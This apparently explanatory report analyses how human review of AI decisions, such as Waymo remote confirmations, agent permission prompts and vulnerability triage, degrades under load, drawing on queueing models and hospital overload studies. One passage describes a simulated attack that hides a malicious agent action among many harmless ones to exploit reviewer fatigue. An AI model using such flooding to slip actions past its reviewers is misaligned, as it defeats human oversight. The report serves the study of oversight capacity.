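On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from remote staff that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. These requests form a review queue in which a human confirms an AI system's proposed action, and the same power cut affected hundreds of the cars that feed it.

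According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company writes that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests", and that the resulting backlog led to delays that added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

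Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. In the affected area, 829 of its cars operated at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual volume and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service less than an hour later, at about 5:55 p.m.

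The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to proceed. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic and other drivers' behavior, and it gives no figure for an ordinary day. The count therefore can't measure the delay in the confirmation queue.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a queue could form. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each confirmation took 30 seconds (an invented figure), all 829 cars asked at once, and all 70 staff did nothing else, one round of answers would take about six minutes. Each car crossed more than eight dark signals on average, so many cars would soon have sent another request, like the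 returning customers in Erlang-R.

The queue affected people outside the company. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers who tried to get cars moved faced a second queue on Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the hotline 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold.

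Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Both changes let Waymo respond to the burst as one event with one cause, and neither requires more staff.

Waymo's account is direct evidence that a common cause can overload the people who confirm AI decisions. It can't be used to test any formula, because neither the blog post nor the filing gives the number of requests, the number of staff on duty that evening or how long cars waited for a reply. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene.

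### Staffing remote supervision

Five years before the power cut, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) applied the hospital formulas to remote support for driverless vehicles in *Beyond safety drivers*. They assumed that driverless vehicles made up a tenth of the fleet, that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that each request took ten minutes to handle. They then used Erlang B to calculate how many remote operators each American metropolitan area would need at peak times so that all operators would be busy for only one request in 1,000.

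They recognized that requests might not be independent. In their example, the first vehicle to reach a fallen tree asks for help, and so do those close behind. To allow for this, they replaced the Poisson variance in the square-root rule with a larger one. The table shows the result when the variance of the number of busy operators is two or four times its mean.

| Area | Independent requests | Variance twice the mean | Variance four times the mean |
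|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | 111 | 122 |
| Phoenix | 43 | 47 | 54 |
| Buffalo | 13 | 14 | 18 |

Burstiness raises the number of operators needed by 18% in New York and 38% in Buffalo, so it affects small centers more, just as small wards need proportionally more spare beds. These figures depend on variance ratios that Hampshire and colleagues assumed, without records of requests to estimate them from.

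Ratios of two or four are reasonable for fallen trees, which affect a few vehicles at a time, but a citywide power cut could affect many more. If 829 vehicles in New York asked for help at once, the 122 operators in the most cautious plan would need more than an hour to answer them all, at ten minutes a case. If the burst of 400 in the earlier example happened about once a week at random times, the weekly number of escalations would have an index of about 30.

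Hampshire and colleagues also discuss a national system modeled on air traffic control, in which centers hand vehicles over to one another. Sharing operators across cities would help with a local event such as the San Francisco power cut, because demand in Phoenix and New York would be normal. It would help much less if a faulty software update caused cars in every city to need help at once. A company that runs one model everywhere faces the same problem, however many offices share reviewers, because a fault in the model could cause escalations in all of them at once.

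## What happens to review time and review quality under load

The waiting times calculated so far for the five reviewers assume that each case takes six minutes, however many are waiting. But hospital staff speed up as work accumulates, then slow down if the pressure lasts.

### How hospital staff change pace

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured two very different jobs at one American teaching hospital. The first was moving patients around the building, which took 13 minutes on average. They compared the times of about 17,000 trips with the share of transporters busy at the time, controlling for the route, the equipment and the transporter. A 20% rise in load cut trip times by about 3%. But after four hours with load ten percentage points above the shift's average, trips took about 0.9% longer.

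The second job was heart and chest surgery, with 2,740 patients who stayed 13 days on average. A 10% rise in the unit's occupancy shortened stays by about 20%, or more than two days. When occupancy ran one percentage point above its usual level for a week, patients admitted afterwards stayed 2% longer, or about six hours. Kc and Terwiesch call this delayed effect "overwork".

The direction of the speed-up is more certain than its size. Load and overwork tend to rise together but have opposite effects, so the estimated effect of each depends on how the model accounts for the other. When Kc and Terwiesch left overwork out of their model, they estimated that a 10% rise in occupancy shortened stays by only about 5%.

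In *Past the Point of Speeding Up* (2017), Berry Jaeker and Tucker used two years of records from 203 California hospitals and found an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. As occupancy rose, stays first grew longer, then shorter because hospitals discharged patients early to free beds. Above 93% occupancy, stays grew longer again. Berry Jaeker and Tucker attribute this last rise to the remaining patients, who needed more work than those already sent home.

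Something similar could happen at a review desk that clears its easy cases first. The average review would take longer towards the end of a busy period, even if no reviewer had slowed down.

Some staff may not speed up at all. *The high price of heavy workloads*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports a study of hospitalists, doctors who treat only hospital inpatients. Once they averaged more than about 15 patient encounters a day, their patients' stays grew longer, by as much as two days at the heaviest workloads. A doctor with too many patients may take longer to get to each discharge.

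### What a change of pace does to the queue

Suppose the five reviewers take six minutes a case when nothing is waiting and four minutes when there is a queue. Together they clear 50 cases an hour at the normal pace and 75 at the faster one. The derivation of Erlang C, which balances the rates at which the number of cases rises and falls, still works if 75 replaces 50 whenever cases are waiting.

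| Escalations an hour | Mean wait at a steady six minutes | Mean wait if reviewers speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| 49 | 57 minutes | 1 minute |
| 62.5 | grows without limit | 4 minutes |
| 70 | grows without limit | 11 minutes |

Delay still rises steeply, but only as arrivals approach 75 an hour. At 49 escalations an hour, the fixed-rate model predicts a wait about 50 times too long for this desk.

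Fatigue, by contrast, lowers the limit. If reviewers slow to seven minutes a case after a hard morning, they can clear only about 43 an hour, so 45 escalations an hour would overload them. The growing queue would then prolong the overwork that slowed them down. Hospital records suggest both effects are possible, but they can't show how large either would be at a review desk.

### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

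Review times also vary from case to case, even when the reviewer's pace is steady. For a single reviewer with Poisson arrivals (the M/G/1 model), the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the exact effect of this variation on the mean wait.

Let S be the mean review time, w the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean, and W the mean wait. A new case has to wait for two things:

- **The cases already in the queue.** By Little's law there are λW of them on average. Each takes S, so together they take λWS, which is ρW.
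- **The rest of the review in progress.** The reviewer is busy a share ρ of the time. A case is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one, so the average time left is S(1 + w²)/2, which can be more than half of S.

Adding the two gives W = ρW + ρS(1 + w²)/2, and therefore

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + w²)/2 × S

Suppose one reviewer receives eight cases an hour and takes six minutes on average to review each, so utilization is 0.8. For this same workload, the mean wait depends on how much review times vary. It is 12 minutes if every review takes exactly six minutes, 24 minutes if review times are exponential, and an hour if most reviews take a few minutes but a few take an hour, so that w is 2.

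### When AI shortens the average task

In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo use this formula to show how AI assistance can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation (w² = 0.10). With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft. In 15% of cases an error escapes the check and creates extra work, which takes about 2.3 hours on average. The mean is then

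0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours

but the occasional repair raises w² to 1.25. The table applies the formula to a team that can supply one hour of work per hour.

| Tasks an hour | Mean wait by hand | Mean wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.90 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, the extra variability outweighs the time saved. Above that rate, the team working by hand is so close to capacity that any reduction in average task time helps a great deal.

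These waits exclude the task itself, which AI shortens by nine minutes on average. Including it, the AI-assisted team takes longer from start to finish only at loads between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and then by little more than a minute. The effect is therefore possible, but with these numbers it would hardly matter to a customer. The numbers are illustrative, and the model treats a check and any later repair as one continuous job. In practice, a failed draft would come back later and might have to queue again.

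In the model, AI can also relieve an overloaded team, but only if checking its drafts and making the expected repairs takes less human time than doing the tasks by hand, however fast the AI produces the drafts. When 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the team cannot keep up by hand, but it can if at least 61% of tasks go through AI. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the team cannot keep up even if every task goes through AI.

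Repairs lengthen the queue in this model because the review team also does the repairs. At many review desks, somebody else handles the errors that reviewers miss. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent payment, the finance department or the customer bears the cost, and the reviewers' queue doesn't grow.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

So far the model has fixed the length of each check. Bartolucci and Vivo then let the reviewer choose it. After a glance at a draft, the reviewer puts the chance of an error at π. Checking for r hours reduces the chance that an error remains to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the checking is. An escaped error costs K. An hour of the reviewer's time costs θ, because other cases have to wait. The reviewer chooses r to minimize the total:

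θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Further checking is worthwhile until the next minute costs as much as it saves, which happens when κKπe^(−κr) = θ. Solving for r gives

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

If π is below θ/(κK), even the first minute costs more than it saves, so the reviewer passes the draft unchecked.

Suppose K is 10 and κ is 2 per hour. If an hour of the reviewer's time is valued at 2, the threshold is 10%, and a draft with a 40% chance of an error gets a 42-minute check. If congestion raises that value to 4, the threshold rises to 20% and the same draft gets 21 minutes. The reviewer always stops when the remaining risk falls to the threshold, so the chance that an error remains after the check doubles from 10% to 20% for every checked draft.

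The value of a reviewer's time depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long the reviewer spends checking. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for both together. In one example, each draft gets less scrutiny when risky drafts become more common, even though the arrival rate stays the same. More drafts need checking, so utilization rises from 50% to 62%, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error would have been checked for about half an hour before the change, but would not be checked after it.

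*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a similar detection curve to predict that when AI becomes more accurate, well-informed workers will check less and the share of defects that escape will stay the same. This prediction holds for an exponential curve but fails for some other shapes. The paper also warns that measuring time alone rewards too much trust in AI, because workers who skip checks finish sooner.

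"Rational" here means only that the reviewer minimizes the cost in the formula. Doing so is reasonable if K includes all the harm an error causes. A reviewer whose manager measures only speed will act as if K were much smaller and check less than the operator wants. The reviewer also has to judge the risk at a glance, so a harmful action that looks routine can fall below the threshold.

The mechanism is a derivation, but people report similar behavior. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI produced its output.

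### Crowded wards and patient harm

Hospitals record some of the harm that follows when staff are overloaded. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) studied 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals who had one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke or pneumonia. For each of a patient's first seven days, they took the highest midnight occupancy the patient had experienced so far. They modelled how the risk of dying that day varied with this occupancy using two straight lines, and estimated from the data where the lines met.

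The best-fitting threshold was 92.5% occupancy, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 96.0%. Occupancy had no significant effect on deaths below that level, but the risk rose steeply above it. Of the 14,321 patients exposed to occupancy above the threshold, 541 died. In the model, 78 of these deaths, or about one in seven, are attributable to crowding.

Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold as the point where a hospital runs out of ways to absorb pressure. Until then, it can use spare beds, ask staff to work overtime, cancel planned operations and rely on people to work harder. After that, staff start to cut corners and make more mistakes under stress. If harm does begin at a threshold, pooling can save lives as well as beds, because it makes very crowded days rarer. They estimate that pooling nearby hospitals would have prevented about a third of the deaths due to crowding.

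The main difficulty is that crowded hospitals send their healthier patients home early. The patients who stay are sicker on average, so the death rate would rise even if care were just as good. To address this, Kuntz and colleagues kept discharged patients in the calculation as if they had survived the full week. They also modelled discharge and death together, which gave a threshold of 92.4%. Neither method rules out a surge of unusually severe illness that both fills the wards and kills more patients. They controlled for the month, but influenza can be much worse in one fortnight than in the rest of the month.

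Kc and Terwiesch found that overwork had a significant effect on deaths in hospital in their surgical unit, but current occupancy did not. Their estimate implies that a rise of ten percentage points in overwork added about 2.2 percentage points to a death rate of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a 7% to a 90% increase in the odds of death. The study of hospitalists found no association between workload and mortality.

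Deaths are also a late sign of trouble. In *Associations of hospital unit occupancy with inpatient falls and fall-risk assessment completion*, Chiu, Sarhangian and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier sign, whether nurses in two Toronto hospitals completed the required assessment of each patient's risk of falling. Using almost 84,000 stays, they estimated separate occupancy thresholds for the assessments and for the falls.

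| Outcome | Threshold | Hazard ratio above it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient falls | 95% occupancy | 2.10 (1.05–4.20) |
| Nurse completes a risk assessment | 77% occupancy | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |

Up to 77% occupancy, busier units completed assessments faster. The completion rate then began to drop at a much lower occupancy than the one at which patient falls began to rise, so a hospital that counted only falls would have missed the first signs of strain.

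The model treats occupancy above the 95% threshold as a continuous quantity, so the effect on falls depends on how far above it the ward is. The hazard ratio therefore does not mean that falls double as soon as a ward passes 95%. The interval is so wide because only 547 patients fell. Chiu and colleagues chose each threshold because it fitted the data best, which tends to exaggerate the association.

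Confounding is a problem here too, because busy units may have frailer patients, and Chiu and colleagues could adjust only for what the records contained, such as age, diagnosis and medication. Staff may also record events late or not at all when they are busy. A nurse might assess a patient but enter the result later, which would make the drop in assessments look larger than it was. The rise in falls would look smaller than it was if staff had no time to report minor ones.

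The thresholds cannot be applied directly to another hospital, because each study measured capacity differently. In Germany, Kuntz and colleagues used the number of patients on the department's busiest night, while in Toronto, Chiu and colleagues used a level that the midnight count exceeded on about one night in five. If a ward had 50 patients on its busiest night and exceeded 45 on about one night in five, the German threshold of 92.5% would be 46 patients and the Toronto threshold of 95% would be 43. An operator cannot use either figure to determine how busy reviewers can safely be.

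### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect the review of AI agents' actions. The simulation used 125 proposed actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. Software gave each action a risk score, allowed those below a cut-off and escalated the rest to one reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

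max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, but the share caught falls to half by the 50th and to a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan tried different cut-offs and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the software allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

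| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating all actions let through more dangerous ones than escalating about two-thirds. Each extra review makes the reviewer slightly worse at later ones. Suppose a tiring reviewer has 20 dangerous actions still to come, and one more review lowers the chance of catching each of them by 0.02. That review adds 0.4 misses on average. If the action reviewed had only a 10% chance of being dangerous, reviewing it would prevent at most 0.1 misses on average.

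The result depends entirely on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data on people. If reviewers stayed perfect, escalating everything would let no dangerous action through. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break or recovers. The actions were unusual too, since Turan chose hard cases and judged 83 of the 125 to be dangerous. The simulation is a good reason to measure fatigue, but an operator should not use 64% or 72% as a target.

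Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a rule that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the rule escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Default denial would not help here, unlike in the earlier flooding example, because the reviewer sees the malicious action and approves it.

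### Tests with human reviewers

In many laboratory experiments, detection declines over a long session, an effect psychologists call a "vigilance decrement". Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues looked for it in the English breast screening programme, where 360 experts examined mammograms from more than a million women (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024).

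As experts read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. Cancer detection did not fall significantly. In part of the study, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both became faster, so easier cases at the end of a session could not explain the change.

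This is much better evidence about people than Turan's assumed curve, and it does not fit that curve. Detection could still have fallen, though, because the confidence interval, compounded over 200 cases, allows a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, although differences between the early and late cases could explain that fall.

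The English experts were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks. The study measured time spent on the task, not the number of cases waiting, so it provides little evidence about an approver with a long queue and a deadline.

Even a reviewer who is neither tired nor busy can miss targets because they are rare. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance. Participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that more accurate AI could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

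Review can become faster and more accurate at the same time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helps people check whether court filings about debts meet legal requirements. With the assistant, reviewers took 26% less time and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. The assistant cited evidence, which probably reduced the time people spent searching for it.

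Studies of people overseeing AI agents are less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

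None of these experiments varied the number of waiting cases and counted misses. Replacing Turan's curve with a measured one would require such an experiment. Until someone runs it, the hospital studies are the closest evidence on how load affects quality, though they concern a very different kind of work.

### How a short queue can hide failing review

Suppose again that the five reviewers receive 62.5 escalations an hour, or 500 in an eight-hour shift, and that 25 of those 500 are harmful. Assume that a six-minute review misses 10% of harmful actions. On Bartolucci and Vivo's detection curve, a four-minute review then misses 22%, provided that enough checking would catch every error. The table compares three ways the desk could respond to this load.

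| Response | Cases waiting at the end of the shift | Automatic denials | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to six minutes, with no time limit | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep to six minutes, and deny after ten minutes | 7 | 106 | 2 |
| Take four minutes whenever cases are waiting | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The third desk has the shortest queue, and a human decides every case, but it approves more than twice as many harmful actions as either of the others. A manager who judged the desks by delay would rate the third desk best and the first desk worst, even though the first desk's reviewers check every case properly. The miss rates are invented, but the third desk will still approve the most harmful actions whenever hurried reviews miss substantially more than unhurried ones.

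Delay is a reliable sign of overload only if reviewers check just as carefully when the queue grows. If they check less carefully, overload leads them to miss more problems, which is much harder to see than delay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can be saturated long before any specific failure gets through.

In the extreme case, users skip review altogether, so no queue forms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

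Average review time is a better warning than queue length, since on the third desk it would fall from six minutes to about four and a half. But a drop is still ambiguous, because the mammogram readers and court reviewers also became faster without a measured loss of accuracy. A long wait is ambiguous too, since Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less even as response times grew.

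*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether approval rates shift as reviewers tire, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Like the fall-risk assessments in Toronto, these measures can show whether people are still doing the checks before any harm appears. However, *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that consistently distinguished good oversight from bad.

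An operator can also measure misses directly by planting harmful-looking actions that the software will never carry out. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. With 50 planted actions, reviewers would miss about five at a 10% miss rate and 11 at 22%. Planted actions add to the reviewers' load. They also make harmful actions less rare, which may improve detection, and the measured miss rate would then be somewhat lower than the rate for real harmful actions on a desk without planted ones.

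## What working review queues show

Operators of review queues seldom publish their logs and usually release only totals. Waymo's account of the San Francisco power cut did not even include the total number of requests. Partial figures can still show which predictions hold for real reviewers.

### Facebook's content reviewers

In 2021, thousands of reviewers at Facebook decided what to do about posts that users had reported or software had flagged. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator the company used to plan this work. A decision took from a few seconds to many minutes, and reviewers could work only on queues that matched their skills, such as knowing a particular language.

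Makhijani and colleagues write that they could not rely on the standard formulas because arrival and service rates changed over time and capacity did not match demand. The harm from a delay was also uncertain, because it depended on how many people would see a post before a reviewer reached it. Their simulator instead replays past cases against the hours when reviewers were logged in.

In one example, the paper tests a plan to move a queue from teams in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas. The spare hours in the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

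| Texas team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Hours of review work | 1,601 | 1,653 |
| Spare hours | 59 | 7 |
| Utilization | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Average turnaround | 189 seconds | 1,343 seconds |

The fixed-rate models make waiting roughly proportional to 1/(1 − ρ) near full utilization, and that factor grows 8.4-fold here. Turnaround grows 7.1-fold, but it includes the review itself, so the match may be closer than it looks. If a review took 34 seconds on average (Makhijani and colleagues give no figure), the wait alone would grow from 155 to 1,309 seconds, also 8.4-fold. But at this load the prediction is very sensitive to the number of spare hours. It would be 7.4-fold with one more spare hour after the move and 9.8-fold with one fewer.

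So a simulator built to handle changing rates and complicated routing still produced about the rise that the simplest formula predicts. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulator takes its review times from past records. A long queue cannot make a simulated reviewer hurry or tire, and the steep rise follows largely from that. Makhijani and colleagues also disguised the numbers on their charts to protect company information, although they say the hours in this example come from historical data. They don't say how many reviewers were on duty at once, so nobody can check whether Erlang C would have predicted 189 seconds.

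The example also shows a limit on pooling. The move adds 52 hours of work in Texas and frees reviewers in India and the Philippines, but under the new plan those reviewers can't take cases from the queue that moved. The company has as much spare capacity overall as before, but cases in Texas wait seven times as long.

### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those alerts went to OpenAI's safety and security teams for review. No real session triggered the highest severity level.

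That averages about 6.7 alerts a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. If each alert took half an hour to review (an invented figure), review would take 3.3 hours a day, well within one person's shift.

The same five-month total could produce very different peak days, depending on whether alerts arrived independently or in batches. If they were independent, 14 or more would arrive on about one day in 120. But many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, who may well have run them in batches. Suppose half of the alerts came from ten one-day exercises. Each exercise would add 50 alerts to the usual three or four. Reviewing that day's alerts would take about 27 hours, so three people working eight hours each could not finish them. The index of dispersion would be about 24.

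The report gives no review times, staff numbers or count of false alarms. OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported separately, and says the monitor had flagged all of them. This is some evidence about what the monitor misses, but it doesn't measure how often human reviewers miss problems.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The rate reported in August was 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen from 7% to 3%. This could have happened because users stopped reading the prompts or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, since anyone who switched to auto mode no longer answered most prompts.

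Approval rates are also a poor measure of misses. If 1% of commands are dangerous and users approve every harmless one, a user who catches all the dangerous commands approves 99% of prompts, and a user who catches one in seven approves 99.9%.

Anthropic has directly measured how often people miss dangerous commands. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, and neither blocked the remaining 110, about one in ten.

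Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, but Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything at first, while most testers missed the dangerous command from the start.

The decline may come from a different mix of testers rather than fatigue. Testers who click through prompts without reading them also get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been more common in the sessions that reached 50. Comparing the same people early and late would separate the two explanations, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

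The study provides little evidence about queueing, because each tester answered prompts from their own session and had no list of cases from other people's agents. The number of earlier prompts measures how much work a person has done, not how much is waiting.

Anthropic's usage data shows people avoiding the review queue. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A log of prompts would omit the commands that run without one, much as hospital admission records omit patients turned away because the ward was full.

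Users pay more attention to requests they care about. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may just want something else.

### The backlog of software flaws

The clearest published case of overload comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its models to look for security flaws in widely used software. A model reports a possible flaw, an outside security firm checks whether it is real, and the software's maintainers then fix it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November. The last column of the table is calculated from these two sets of totals.

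| | 22 May | 2 November | Average a day in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Candidates arrived more than three times as fast as the outside firms reviewed them. The number of candidates without an outside review grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At 27 reviews a day, the firms would need over three years to clear that backlog, even if the models found no more candidates. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

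This agrees with the prediction that the backlog grows when utilization exceeds 1. Part of that agreement is true by definition, since a backlog always equals arrivals minus departures. But the prediction could still have failed if the firms had kept pace by reviewing faster or hiring more reviewers, and they didn't keep pace.

The arrival rate was far from constant. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) recorded a total of 26,153 candidates on 8 September. Arrivals therefore averaged about 29 a day from May until then and about 215 a day over the next eight weeks. Some of the jump may come from record-keeping. VulnCheck, a security company, notes that Anthropic updates its public ledger of findings in occasional batches, and the November total may include models that the May total did not.

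News coverage used a much lower figure for fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed in the ledger as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 12% by the dashboard's figures. The ledger's figure is probably too low, because VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Neither figure includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026).

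About 4,500 reported flaws are in a second queue, waiting for maintainers to patch them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company paces its reports to the volume a project already has, so arrivals depend on the length of the queue. A model that assumes independent arrivals would be wrong for this queue and would probably overestimate how fast it grows.

Anthropic also began sending some findings to maintainers without an outside review, and had sent 3,225 this way by 2 November. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request and check findings themselves. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models found.

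This moves work from one queue to the other. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. The false-alarm rate was 76% among the 25 he had decided, compared with 6% among the findings the firms reviewed. One project is a small sample, and the firms use a looser standard that counts a real flaw as valid even if someone else has already reported it.

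Findings can also leave the queue without their report leading to a fix. VulnCheck counts 1,654 of the 7,349 findings in the ledger as duplicates. It argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. That would work like abandonment in Erlang-A, but some of these findings may already have been duplicates when they arrived.

None of this shows how carefully the firms check. They confirmed 90.8% of candidates up to May and about 96% of those they reviewed afterwards. The models may have improved, or the firms may have become quicker to agree with them. Planting some false findings among the real ones would show which happened.

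### Review of AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer.

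By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The last column of the table combines these figures with the changes in how the company handled each request.

| How people reviewed the request | Share before | Share after | Number per reviewer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
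| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.1 times |
| Approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% | about 2 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 6 times |

Reviewers commented on about as many requests as before, and nearly all of the extra requests went through with a silent approval or no human review. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and their coverage rose from about 19% to about 84% of requests. Commented review behaved much like a ward with a fixed number of beds that sends extra patients elsewhere. Some work waited longer, since the time from start to finish rose and the queue for commented reviews never returned to its earlier speed. But He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up mainly by sending work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

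This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's model of selective checking predicts for a congested team, but He and colleagues did not measure how risky each request looked to its reviewer. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have checked it carefully. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that this measure misses many defects. They also studied only one company, which was unusual in setting no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools.

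The trend may be different elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, across many software projects, agents' pull requests are less likely than people's to get a review, but the share that do is growing.

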